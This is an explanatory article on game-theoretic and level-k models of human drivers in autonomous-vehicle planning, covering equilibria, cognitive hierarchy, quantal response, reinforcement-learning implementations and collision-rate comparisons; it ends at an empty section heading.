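# Level-k and game-theoretic models of human drivers in autonomous vehicle planning

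## What does it mean to model a driver as a strategic reasoner?

Game-theoretic driver models are mathematical models of how people drive when the best action depends on what other drivers do. Game theory is the mathematics of such interdependent choices. Each driver is modeled as a player who has a few possible moves, scores each possible outcome of the encounter, and chooses a move with the others' likely moves in mind. According to *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2019), engineers want such models both to simulate traffic realistic enough to test and tune a self-driving car and to design control software that drives more like a person. The level-k model, in which each player thinks only a limited number of steps about the others, began in experimental economics in the 1990s. Researchers applied it to aircraft pilots and then to car drivers during the 2010s.

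### A merge as a game

A driver on an on-ramp in dense traffic is running out of lane, and a car on the main road is level with the only usable gap. The ramp driver can merge or hang back, and the main-road driver can ease off to let the other in or keep going and close the gap. Merging is the right choice if the main-road driver eases off, but a terrible one otherwise. The main-road driver has not decided in advance either and is watching the ramp car for signs of what it will do, because braking would avoid a collision if the ramp car merges but is pointless if it hangs back.

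To turn this into a game, the modeller assigns each driver a payoff for each outcome, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that driver. Driving models usually calculate this number with a reward function. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) gives the typical terms for a lane change: penalties for sudden braking, short following distances and collision risk, and rewards for maintaining speed. For the merge, suppose the payoffs are these, with the merging driver's first in each cell.

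| | Main-road driver yields | Main-road driver holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver merges** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging driver waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each driver prefers to go first. Going second is a small loss (the merging driver slots in behind the other car). If both hang back, a gap opens that nobody uses. If both go, they crash. The numbers are invented, and −10 is much too mild for a real collision, but small numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

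A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what one assumes about the other player. In symbols, if the other driver takes action b with probability P(b), the expected payoff of action a is

U(a) = Σ P(b) · u(a, b), summed over the other driver's actions b,

and the best response is the a that makes U(a) largest. Let q be the probability that the main-road driver yields. Merging is then worth 2q − 10(1 − q) = 12q − 10 to the merging driver, and waiting is worth 1 − q. Merging wins only when q is above 11/13, about 85%.

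This shows what goes wrong if a planner predicts first and plans afterwards. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose decisions the software computes, usually the autonomous one. Suppose its prediction module has learned from recorded merges that main-road drivers yield 70% of the time. With q = 0.7, the planner finds that merging is worth −1.6 and waiting 0.3, so it waits. But suppose the 70% is an average over two kinds of recordings, equally common. When the ramp car edged over early, the other driver yielded 95% of the time, and when it hung back, the other driver yielded 45% of the time. Merging is then worth 1.4 if the ego vehicle edges over, while waiting is worth 0.55 if it hangs back, so it should have merged. The planner needed a separate forecast for each of its possible actions, but its single forecast ignored how the other driver would respond to them.

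*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of "single-agent" methods that treat other road users as part of the environment, with behaviour that is fixed in advance or comes from a separate model. According to the paper, these methods need little computation and are simpler to train. They also suit an automated vehicle's limited knowledge, since it must infer other people's intentions from motion and context, so that limit is no argument against them. Their weakness is that they leave out how the other driver's choice depends partly on the automated vehicle's own.

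### Equilibrium, and who goes first

The standard tool for two people who are each guessing about the other is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others. For two drivers the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium if

u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′.

Neither driver can gain by changing course alone. Lin and Tian state the same condition for any number of vehicles.

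The merging game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In one, the merging driver merges and the main-road driver yields. Neither gains by switching, because the merging driver would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting and the main-road driver from 1 to −10 by holding. In the other, the merging driver waits and the main-road driver holds. Here the merging driver would drop from 1 to −10 by merging and the main-road driver from 2 to 0 by yielding. In a third equilibrium both drivers randomise, which requires each driver's two options to be worth the same. If the main-road driver yields with probability q, merging is worth 12q − 10 and waiting is worth 1 − q, and these are equal at q = 11/13. If the merging driver merges with probability p, yielding is worth p and holding is worth −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p, and these are equal at p = 2/13. So the merging driver merges about 15% of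 the time and the main-road driver yields about 85% of the time.

Oddly, each driver's probabilities in this mixed equilibrium depend only on the *other* driver's payoffs, because they are set to keep the other driver indifferent between their options. Both drivers also do badly, with an expected payoff of 2/13 (about 0.15) each, while even the less favoured driver in either of the other two equilibria gets 1.

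Equilibrium has two weaknesses as a model of driving. It requires each driver to hold correct beliefs about the other, but does not explain how two strangers would form them. It also does not predict which of several equilibria will occur. On a real road, a priority rule or local habit probably determines this, but then the prediction comes from the rule or habit rather than from the equilibrium concept.

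A Stackelberg game gets rid of the second problem by giving the players an order. A leader commits to an action, the follower sees it and best responds, and the leader chooses with that response in mind:

the leader picks the a that maximises u_L(a, BR_F(a)),

where BR_F(a) is the follower's best response to a. This is the conditional forecast that the predict-then-plan software lacked. If the merging driver leads, merging brings a yield (payoff 2) and waiting brings a hold (payoff 1), so the merging driver merges. If the main-road driver leads, holding makes the merging driver wait, and the main-road driver gets the 2. Whoever leads gets their favourite outcome, so the prediction hangs on who the leader is, and both drivers would like it to be them. Lin and Tian list Stackelberg games as a common choice for on-ramp merging, along with Bayesian games, in which a driver does not know the other's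 payoffs and keeps probabilities over the kinds of driver the other might be. Albaba and Yildiz add a practical objection: the Stackelberg calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of drivers grows.

### One or two steps of reasoning

People often do not reason their way to an equilibrium, and sometimes barely think about the other party at all. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) gives the example of the sign on the back of trucks that reads "If you can't see my mirrors, I can't see you". The sign is there because drivers understand how mirrors work but forget to consider what another driver can see.

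The laboratory evidence starts with a guessing game called the beauty contest. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to newspaper contests in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would pick. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people each choose a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, won 20 German marks (about $13). Because the average cannot exceed 100, no sensible guess in the two-thirds game exceeds 67. If everybody sees that, no sensible guess exceeds 45. Repeating this reasoning leads to the only equilibrium, in which everybody chooses 0.

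Nobody in the one-half and two-thirds sessions of Nagel's guessing game chose 0 in the first round. Nagel's explanation is that people start from 50, the average of random guessing, and reason a few steps from there. In the two-thirds game, a step-1 player best responds to an average of 50 and chooses 33, and a step-2 player expects others to choose 33 and chooses 22. In general, a step-n player chooses 50 · pⁿ, where p is the fraction in the rules. In both kinds of session, almost half of the choices fell close to step 1 or step 2, with few in the interval between them, and only 6 to 10% lay at step 3 or beyond. This is the result behind the claim that most people reason one or two steps, though "almost half" is more accurate.

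Given what the other players actually guessed, the winning guess was about 25 in the two-thirds sessions and about 13.5 in the one-half sessions. Both correspond to step 2, so reasoning further would not have helped. A player who stops at a low step may therefore be a capable reasoner with realistic expectations of the other players. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop early mainly because they expect others to, though they call the evidence inconclusive.

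The beauty contest is an imperfect stand-in for traffic because nobody in a crowd of 15 is thinking about any one other player in particular, whereas two merging drivers are thinking about each other. In *On Players' Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) used two-person games with three options each and sorted their subjects into five boundedly rational types according to the model each had of the other player. Crawford and colleagues think the most common type in that paper, a complicated one that best responds to an estimated mixture of other types, fits the data a little too flexibly. A later experiment they report, in which 88 subjects played 16 different two-person guessing games, gives clearer evidence. In at least 7 of the 16 games, 43 subjects guessed exactly as a single rule prescribes: 20 followed the one-step rule, 12 the two-step rule, 3 the three-step rule and 8 equilibrium.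 After stricter checks, the experimenters left 33 of the 88 unclassified, mostly because their choices had no visible structure.

All of these experiments captured people's first responses to an unfamiliar game, which is where Crawford and colleagues explicitly expect level-k to do well. With enough practice at similar games, play tends to drift towards equilibrium. This is a problem for applying the model to drivers, who have merged thousands of times. Albaba and Yildiz partly answer it by arguing that level-k suits people without a long history of dealing with *each other*, whose first assumptions may well be wrong. Two drivers meeting on an on-ramp fit that description, but they still have years of practice at merging. The laboratory results make level-k a reasonable model to try, but only traffic data can show whether it fits drivers.

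### Level-k on the on-ramp

In the level-k model, a level-0 driver follows a fixed rule and does not reason about the others. A level-k driver, for k of 1 or more, best responds to the assumption that everyone else is level-(k−1). Writing πₖ for the policy of a level-k driver, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, the definition is

πₖ = a best response to πₖ₋₁,

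with π₀ chosen by the modeller.

Suppose level-0 drivers simply go, merging if they are on the ramp and holding if they are on the main road. Level-1 drivers expect this, so they wait on the ramp or yield on the main road, because giving way has a payoff of 1 and going has a payoff of −10. When two level-1 drivers meet, both hesitate and neither uses the open gap. Level-2 drivers expect the other driver to give way, so they merge from the ramp or hold on the main road. Two level-2 drivers therefore crash, each having reasoned correctly from a wrong belief about the other. The pattern repeats at higher levels, with level 3 behaving like level 1 and level 4 like level 2, so an encounter goes smoothly only when an odd-level driver meets an even-level one.

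Crawford and colleagues analyze a close relative of this game and find that level-k reasoning can help players coordinate. If a share v of the population reasons at odd levels, two players make compatible choices 2v(1 − v) of the time, which reaches a half when the population splits evenly. This is often better than the mixed equilibrium achieves in their game, because a player who reasons one step further predicts the other's choice and adapts to it, much as a Stackelberg follower would. But both kinds of mismatch give a payoff of zero in their game, whereas in the merge one of them is a collision. With half the drivers at level 1 and half at level 2, half of the merge encounters resolve, a quarter end in mutual hesitation and a quarter in a crash. The average payoff per driver is −1.75, compared with 0.15 in the mixed equilibrium.

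Changing the −10 to −100 would not alter any of these choices. A level-2 driver is certain that the other will give way, so the payoff for a crash does not affect its decision. This is a serious flaw in a model of driving, and one reason why hardly anyone uses plain level-k without adding some uncertainty or noise.

The choice of level-0 matters just as much. If a level-0 driver tosses a coin, the usual assumption in the laboratory, the level-1 driver on the ramp gets −4 from merging and 0.5 from waiting, so the higher levels come out as before. If a level-0 driver is timid, and waits or yields, the behaviour at each level reverses, and two level-1 drivers now crash. Albaba and Yildiz acknowledge this sensitivity and call level-0 the anchoring level for that reason. In economics, Crawford and colleagues argue that level-0 people hardly exist, and that level-0 is best read as a level-1 player's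 simple picture of others. Traffic modellers can read it that way too, but a simulator that puts level-0 cars on the road treats level-0 drivers as real.

### Mixing the levels

The cognitive hierarchy model, from Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, drops the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level down. A level-k player believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels, in the right proportions relative to one another. The population follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ,

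f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!,

and a level-k player's belief about the share at level h is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] for h below k, and 0 otherwise.

The player then takes the action with the highest expected payoff against that mixture. The model assumes that no player believes anyone else thinks as hard as they do. Camerer and colleagues justify this by people's well-documented tendency to overrate their own skill. Their estimates of τ averaged about 1.6 over 24 beauty-contest data sets and had a median of 1.55 over 60 other games, so they suggest 1.5 as a default for new games. The estimates vary widely, though, with values of almost 0 for community-college students in some small-group contests and 3.7 for game theorists.

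With τ = 1.5, the population is 22% level-0, 33% level-1 and 25% level-2, and the rest are at higher levels. A level-2 driver considers only the first two groups, whose shares rescale to 40% and 60%. If the level-0 driver still simply goes, a level-2 driver on the ramp expects "hold" with probability 0.4 and "yield" with probability 0.6. Merging is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8 and waiting is worth 0.4, so the driver waits. The calculation is the same for a level-2 driver on the main road, who yields. The two level-2 drivers who crashed under level-k now both give way, because a 40% chance of meeting a driver who won't is too high when a crash has a payoff of −10.

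Higher levels do the same. As k rises, a driver's estimate of the share of level-0 drivers falls towards the true value of 22%, but merging is the better choice only when the chance of "hold" is below 2/13, or 15%. So in this population, no driver above level-0 ever goes first, and every crash is between two level-0 drivers. If τ exceeds about 1.87, drivers at a high enough level start to merge. Merging also starts if level-0 drivers toss a coin, because a level-3 driver then puts the chance of "hold" at just under 14% and merges.

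### Noisy choice

Real people do not always pick the better option, and they slip more often when little is at stake. Quantal response replaces the best response with a probability for each action that rises with its expected payoff. The usual form is the logit rule,

P(a) = exp(λ · U(a)) / Σ exp(λ · U(a′)), summed over all available actions a′,

where λ sets how sharp the choice is. At λ = 0 the driver picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a strict best response. With two actions only the difference in expected payoff matters.

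If a merging driver expects the other to hold, waiting is worth 1 and merging −10, a difference of 11, so the probability of waiting is 1 / (1 + e^(−11λ)). At λ = 0.1 that is 0.75, which means the driver pulls out in front of a car that will not give way one time in four. At λ = 0.5 it is over 0.99. If the same driver expects the other to yield, the difference is only 2, and at λ = 0.5 the driver merges 73% of the time and needlessly waits the other 27%. Errors become less frequent as the payoff they lose increases, which *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) presents as the central idea. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ is meaningful only relative to the payoffs, which complicates estimating both from recorded traffic.

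Quantal response describes how one person chooses given a belief, so it can be combined with any account of how that belief forms. Economists often add it to level-k players as an error term. If instead both players choose noisily and hold correct beliefs about each other's noise, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined this equilibrium as a fixed point of the process and showed that such equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. In the merging game's quantal response equilibrium at λ = 0.1, the ramp car merges about 42% of the time and the other driver yields about 58% of the time.

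Researchers have long argued about whether quantal response equilibrium is too flexible. If the errors may follow any distribution, it can reproduce any behaviour in a given game, and so explains nothing. Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses it that way. When errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action, as in ordinary statistical models of choice, the theory rules out a great deal of behaviour. They seem to be right about standard practice, but the theory's predictions still depend heavily on a modest-looking assumption about noise.

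For the same four payoffs, the models differ a good deal in how they expect an encounter to end:

| Model | Crash | Both hesitate | One goes, the other gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 2% | 72% | 26% |
| Level-k, half level-1 and half level-2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5, level-0 goes | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 0.1 | 17% | 34% | 49% |

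None of these crash rates looks realistic for an on-ramp, partly because the −10 penalty for a crash is mild, but mostly because the game has only one move. A real merge lasts several seconds. The ramp car drifts towards the line, the other driver may ease off slightly, and both can change their minds several times before any collision.

### From one move to many

Once a game has many moves, a best response is no longer a matter of comparing two numbers. An action now affects which situations come up later, and the driver has to weigh all of that. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to compute it. A program, the learner, acts in a simulated environment by trial and error. At each step it observes the state s (positions and speeds, say), takes an action a and receives a reward r. It looks for the policy that maximises the total reward over time,

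r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a crash worth −10 that lies three steps ahead counts as −7.3 now. One basic method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step it nudges the estimate towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

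where s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the size of the nudge. As Albaba and Yildiz explain, with enough visits to every state and action and suitably shrinking nudges the estimates converge to the true values, and the best response is then to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

Level-k models work well with reinforcement learning because a level-k driver only has to best respond to a policy that is already known. Every other driver on the road follows the level-(k−1) policy, so a problem with dozens of simultaneous decision-makers becomes a problem with one learner. In a sense, this brings back the assumption that made predict-then-plan fail, since the other drivers are again part of the environment. But level-k fixes the other drivers' policies, whereas a forecast fixes their paths. A policy can respond to the learner's actions,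 so a learner that edges towards the lane line in simulation learns whether the driver beside it brakes.

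## How is a level-k driver built for continuous traffic?

Since a best response to a known policy needs only one learner, modellers can build the levels one at a time, each on top of the last. In their 2019 review, Albaba and Yildiz set this out as a recipe:

1. Write a level-0 policy by hand.
2. Fill a simulated road with cars that follow it, and add one more car, the learner, which starts out choosing its actions at random.
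3. Train the learner by reinforcement learning until its average reward stops rising. The policy it has reached is the level-1 policy.
4. Refill the road with level-1 cars, add a new learner, and train it in the same way to get the level-2 policy.
5. Repeat up to the highest level wanted.

Afterwards the modeller can put cars of every level on the same road, where each car follows its own policy and reacts to the others. The review mentions that a learner could also train against all the lower levels at once, much as in the cognitive hierarchy, but the driving models below train each level against the one beneath it.

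The trained policy is only roughly a best response, because training stops after a limited time and some of the algorithms can settle on a policy that is better than its close variants but not the best overall. Any odd behavior the level-1 car learns also becomes part of the level-2 car's training environment.

### A driver in a table

The early highway models stored the whole policy in a table. *Game Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2017), by Li, Oyler and colleagues, describes a simulated three-lane highway for testing self-driving software. Each driver sees five cars: the one directly ahead, and the nearest one ahead and behind in each neighbouring lane. For each car, the driver registers a distance (close, nominal or far) and a trend (approaching, stable or moving away). With the driver's own lane, that makes eleven observations with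 three possible values each, or 3¹¹ = 177,147 situations. The categories are coarse because people judge distances only roughly. Li and colleagues leave out the car directly behind because, they argue, drivers trust it not to hit them.

In every situation the driver has seven actions: keep going, speed up or slow down gently, speed up or slow down hard, and change lane to the left or right. The reward at each time step is

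R = w₁ · c + w₂ · v + w₃ · h + w₄ · e.

Here c is −1 if another car enters the driver's safe zone, a 6 by 2 metre box, and 0 otherwise. The term v rises with speed, h is −1, 0 or 1 for a close, nominal or far car ahead, and e is a penalty for effort. Li and colleagues set the weights on c, v, h and e at 10,000, 5, 1 and 1. Driving at the top speed of 98 km/h instead of the middle speed of 80 km/h earns 10 more points per step, and violating the safe zone loses 10,000, so ten steps at top speed offset roughly a 1% risk of a violation. The weights determine how much danger the simulated drivers accept, and Li and colleagues left fitting them to traffic data for later work.

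Li and colleagues trained the learner with an algorithm by Jaakkola and colleagues, designed for learners that see only part of their situation. All seven actions start out equally likely in every situation. Whenever one action looks better than the situation's average, the algorithm adds 0.01 to its probability and rescales the rest. The finished policy is a table that lists the seven probabilities for each situation. Some situations come up too rarely for training to change their probabilities much, so Li and colleagues use the level-0 rule there instead. A level-2 driver in this simulator therefore behaves like a level-0 driver in some unusual situations, where its behaviour might matter most.

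They stopped at level 2, since laboratory subjects rarely reason further. In one of their simulations, the test car has an empty lane ahead, and another car is slightly ahead in the next lane. A level-1 driver would accelerate, because the level-0 cars it trained with never change lane. The level-2 driver trained among cars that do change lane, so it keeps its speed in case the other car pulls across.

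A higher level does not mean a safer driver, though. Li and colleagues tested each type of car in traffic made up of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, a mix taken from laboratory experiments. The level-0 car had the fewest safe-zone violations, because it never overtakes, and the level-1 car had the most. Li and colleagues suggest that level-2 cars cope better than level-1 cars with unfamiliar traffic because they trained in harder traffic.

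### From five neighbours to nine

Driver models that rely on tables can take in only limited information about surrounding traffic. Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, suspected that this was why earlier simulated drivers crashed so often. Their driver observes up to nine cars: the one ahead, and the nearest ahead and behind in each of the two lanes on either side. Each car has three possible distance categories and three possible trends, and the road has five lanes, so there are 3¹⁸ × 5, or about 1.94 billion, possible situations.

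The earlier five-lane tables had at most 295,245 situations, and adding four more neighbours multiplies the table size by 6,561. In their review, Albaba and Yildiz calculate that training computation for the Jaakkola algorithm grows with the square of the number of situations, because every step updates running totals for the whole table. By that formula, the larger table would need about 43 million times as much computation.

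Deep Q-learning (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. The network takes a description of the situation and estimates Q, the total expected reward, for each of the seven actions. Similar situations get similar estimates, even if one of them never came up in training. *Predicting human behavior using static and dynamic models* (Albaba, 2021), a master's thesis that also presents the same model, describes a network with 19 inputs (two for each neighbour, plus one for the lane), three hidden layers of 256, 256 and 128 units, and seven outputs.

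The learner drives on a simulated 600-metre closed loop among 125 cars of the level below. That leaves about 24 metres of lane per car, close to the average density in the US-101 recordings described below. Partway through training the number of cars drops to 100 and later returns to 125, so the learner also drives in lighter traffic. The program stores the last 2,000 experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. It repeatedly draws a random batch of them and moves the network's estimates towards the same target as in ordinary Q-learning, or towards the reward alone if the car crashed. The discount factor γ is 0.975, so a reward 27 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

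During training, the learner picks its actions by the logit rule of quantal response, with Q as the expected payoff. λ rises from 0.02 to 1, so the choices are nearly random at the start and still somewhat random at the end. Albaba and Yildiz want this randomness because a model of people should give probabilities rather than a single fixed reaction. It also reduces the flaw that made two level-2 drivers crash in the merging game, because a driver trained among noisy cars sometimes meets one that does not give way. The method is slightly inconsistent, however, because the Q-learning update assumes that the driver will take the best action from the next step on, when it will in fact keep choosing noisily.

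Albaba and Yildiz trained three levels, each for 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, which took about 20 hours per level on a single consumer computer. The learner takes at most 500,000 steps at each level, so even if it never saw the same situation twice, it would meet fewer than one in 3,800 of the two billion possible situations. The finished policy therefore depends almost entirely on the network generalizing from similar situations it met in training.

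In a second version, called c-DQN, the network receives the actual distances and relative speeds instead of the categories. Albaba and Yildiz added it because coarse categories can lead to bad decisions at critical moments. For example, cars 12 metres and 26 metres ahead fall into the same category. Training c-DQN took about as long as training the categorised version.

### What the level-0 driver does

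Both highway models use a level-0 driver who watches only the car ahead and never changes lane. Their rules differ in one line:

| Car ahead | Li and colleagues | Albaba and Yildiz (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Close and approaching | Brake hard | Brake hard |
| Close and stable, or nominal and approaching | Brake | Brake |
| Nominal and moving away, or far | Keep speed | Accelerate |
| Anything else | Keep speed | Keep speed |

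The categories also differ, with "close" meaning under 21 metres in the first model and under 11 metres in the second. Because of the one changed line, traffic recovers under the second rule. Under the first, a car that has braked never speeds up again, so a road full of such cars can only get slower.

Other authors choose quite different level-0 policies. Albaba and Yildiz list policies that pick every action with equal probability, repeat one action whatever happens, or follow if-then rules based on experience. The repeated action comes from models of aircraft pilots, where flying straight on is a sensible default. On a crowded highway, repeating one action would mean driving into the car ahead. Random choice, the usual choice in laboratory experiments, would make cars swerve and brake for no reason, and would probably teach the level-1 driver to keep away from everybody.

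The if-then rule is a reasonable choice for traffic, but it affects what higher-level drivers learn. A level-1 driver trained among cars that never change lanes never has a car cut in front of it, so level-2 is the first level to learn about that. This results from the rule written for level-0, and nothing suggests that real people need a second step of reasoning to know that other cars change lanes.

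### Hand-chosen rewards

None of these policies comes from fitting a model to real drivers. The level-0 rule is written by hand, and the higher levels come from maximising a reward that is also written by hand. In the 2020 model it is

R = w₁ · c + w₂ · s + w₃ · d + w₄ · e,

with these terms:

- c is −1 for a crash, which includes leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.
- s is the driver's speed minus the midpoint of the allowed range, divided by the maximum. It runs from −0.5 at standstill to 0.5 at the limit of 55 miles per hour.
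- d is −1, 0 or 1 when the car ahead is close, nominal or far.
- e is 0 for keeping speed, −0.25 for gentle and −0.5 for hard acceleration or braking, and −1 for a lane change.

Albaba and Yildiz do not report the values of the weights, which makes the model hard to reproduce.

The effort term shows how much freedom the modeller has. In the 2017 model, hard braking takes five times as much effort as a lane change. In the 2020 model, a lane change takes twice as much effort as hard braking. Yildiz co-authored both papers. Either ranking is defensible, since a lane change can be tiring in heavy traffic and trivial on an open road. But they describe drivers with different preferences, and neither is based on measurements of driving.

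Recorded traffic does enter the 2020 model, in a limited way. The US Department of Transportation recorded vehicle positions on a stretch of the US-101 freeway in Los Angeles, and the set that Albaba and Yildiz use covers 2,168 drivers in a quarter of an hour on one morning. It contributes three things:

- *The distance categories.* About half of the gaps between cars lay between 11 and 27 metres, and this range became "nominal".
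- *The size of the actions.* "Accelerate", for example, draws a random value between 0.5 and 2.5 m/s², and hard braking a value around 3.5 m/s², following the spread of accelerations in the recordings.
- *The density of the traffic.*

How a driver chooses between those actions in a given situation does not depend on the recordings at all.

Albaba and Yildiz present this as a strength, because a model that has not learned from the data cannot overfit to the quirks of one data set. That is correct, and it makes their Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison with recorded drivers, which they ran after training, a fairer test. But nothing in the construction pulls the policy towards what people do. If the reward weights are wrong, more training only produces a driver who is better at pursuing the wrong thing, and changing even one weight means training all three levels again.

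### A driver who cannot change level

A level-k policy is a best response to traffic of one level, but real traffic mixes levels. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021; Yıldız is spelled Yildiz above) measures what happens when a level-k driver meets traffic of a level its policy was not built for. The setting is an on-ramp based on recordings from the I-80 freeway near San Francisco, with a 305-metre stretch of main road and a 145-metre zone in which ramp cars have to merge. Every half second, a driver picks one of five accelerations or, on the ramp, merges. The same policy covers both roads, so a trained driver can either drive on the main road or merge from the ramp.

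The reward has six terms. Four resemble the earlier ones (collisions, headway, speed and effort). The other two penalise staying on the ramp and stopping unnecessarily, because learners in this setting tend to get stuck. A car that stops on the ramp during a jam may learn that standing still avoids collisions, and stay there after the jam clears. Köprülü and Yıldız report that reward fell suddenly during training when this happened, and attribute the learners' recovery to random exploration.

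Their level-0 driver uses time to collision, the gap to another car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. On both the ramp and the main road, the driver brakes hard if that time falls below about 4 seconds and gently if it falls below 7. On the ramp, the driver becomes more likely to try merging as it nears the end of the lane, and merges if the gaps ahead and behind are large enough. On the main road, the driver ignores the ramp and makes no room for merging cars.

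After training levels 1 to 3, Köprülü and Yıldız ran 1,050 simulated episodes for each combination they tested, with 4 to 28 cars on the road. The table gives the share of episodes in which the test car had a collision. In mixed traffic, the other cars are a random blend of levels 0 to 3. The dynamic driver in the last column is their proposed remedy.

| Surrounding traffic | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 | Dynamic |
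|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 | 1.5% | | | |
| Level-1 | 20.7% | 2.3% | | |
| Level-2 | | 6.9% | 2.8% | |
| Level-3 | | | 4.7% | |
| Dynamic | | | | 1.2% |
| Mixed | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 1.5% |

Drivers at each level do well in the traffic they trained in and worse among drivers of their own level. For level-1 drivers, the accident rate rises sharply, from 1.5% to 20.7%. If anything, the 20.7% is too low, because Köprülü and Yıldız tested the last five saved versions of the policy from each training run in traffic of its own level and kept the one with the fewest accidents. The level-1 driver did worse still in mixed traffic, presumably because level-2 and level-3 drivers are even less like the cars it trained with.

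Of the level-1 driver's 390 collisions in mixed traffic, about 350 were with the car ahead, and about 40 came from merging into a car on the main road. A likely reason is that the level-1 driver had only ever followed cars that brake by a simple rule, and was unprepared for cars that slow down for other reasons, such as letting someone in. Köprülü and Yıldız do not test this explanation. Level-2 and level-3 drivers had only 41 and 64 collisions, about half of them from merging.

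All of this counts against the level-k model as a description of people. A person who guesses wrong about the surrounding drivers will usually notice within seconds and drive differently, but a fixed level-1 model never updates its assumption about them, even when that leads to a collision.

### Choosing a level at every step

Köprülü and Yıldız's remedy is to make the level itself the thing the driver chooses. They first train levels 1 to 3 in the usual way. Then they train a further policy that has only three actions, "act as level-1", "act as level-2" and "act as level-3". Every half second this policy looks at the current situation and picks a level, and the policy of that level picks the driving action. The chance of action a in situation s is therefore

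P(a | s) = Σ P(m | s) · πₘ(a | s), summed over the levels m = 1, 2, 3,

where P(m | s) is the probability of choosing level m. The result is always a weighted average of what the three levels would do, so the driver can never take an action that all three levels rule out. This is what Köprülü and Yıldız mean when they argue that the model keeps human limits on reasoning. The new learner trains in traffic with a fresh random blend of levels 0 to 3 in each episode, which took about three hours.

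In mixed traffic the dynamic driver collided in 1.5% of episodes (16 collisions), against 3.9% (41 collisions) for the best fixed-level driver. The difference is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear because only the dynamic driver had trained in mixed traffic. The level-1 driver also collided in 1.5% of episodes in the traffic it trained in. Testing whether choosing between levels helps would require comparing the dynamic driver with an ordinary learner that trains in the same mixed traffic and picks its driving actions directly. Köprülü and Yıldız do not report such a comparison. Without it, the result supports training in varied traffic at least as well as it supports the idea that drivers switch levels.

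The word "dynamic" also slightly overstates what the driver does. The driver keeps no record of what its neighbours did and does not estimate how they reason. It responds only to present positions and speeds, so if those are the same, it chooses the same mixture of levels whether the car beside it has just yielded three times or has been blocking it for ten seconds. Köprülü and Yıldız accept this limit because keeping a separate belief about every neighbour becomes unmanageable in dense traffic. Other models do keep such beliefs, usually about one other car.

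In their review two years earlier, Albaba and Yildiz had already called choosing among pre-trained levels only a partial solution, since the levels themselves never change. They would prefer a driver that watches the others, updates its estimate of their policy, and computes a new best response, but that would require a full training run in the middle of a merge. In the thesis, Albaba tries a method that needs less computation, in which another driver's level is a number that drifts during an encounter, and tests it on only two recorded merges.

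### Simulated crashes and real ones

A collision rate of 1.5% per episode is far worse than human performance. Albaba and Yildiz give the American average as 2 crashes per million miles. An episode in the merging study covers at most 305 metres, or 0.19 miles, so 1,050 episodes cover at most about 200 miles. Sixteen collisions in that distance is a rate of at least 80,000 per million miles, about 40,000 times the American average. The level-1 driver in mixed traffic collides about twice per mile.

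The comparison is rough. Merging in dense traffic is more dangerous than average driving, and the simulator makes crashes more likely because its drivers can react only every half second and complete a merge in a single step. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 40,000. One quarter-hour of the I-80 recordings contains 1,835 drivers, and if 1.5% of them had crashed, there would have been about 28 collisions in 15 minutes. The percentages are useful for comparing simulated drivers on the same road, but they tell us very little about how often people crash.

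Albaba and Yildiz make the stronger claim that their highway drivers' wider field of view brings crash rates down to realistic levels, but their simulations are too short to show it. For each level, they ran 100 episodes of 100 seconds at each of 11 traffic densities. Even if the test car always drove at the speed limit, it would cover only about 1,700 miles. At the real crash rate, one would expect no crash in that distance, and a single crash would amount to about 600 per million miles. A simulated driver with 100 times the human crash rate would most likely complete the test without crashing.

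## How are drivers' preferences, rationality and reasoning levels estimated from recorded traffic?

The simulated drivers in the highway and merging models had rewards chosen by their designers. To estimate rewards and reasoning from real traffic, researchers instead start with recordings and look for the driver model that would most plausibly have produced them. A recording contains little more than positions over time, so they have to infer the rest. They usually estimate the weights in the reward function (for instance, how much a driver minds braking compared with losing speed), the rationality parameter λ, which sets how reliably a driver picks the better action, and the level k.

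### The likelihood of a recorded action

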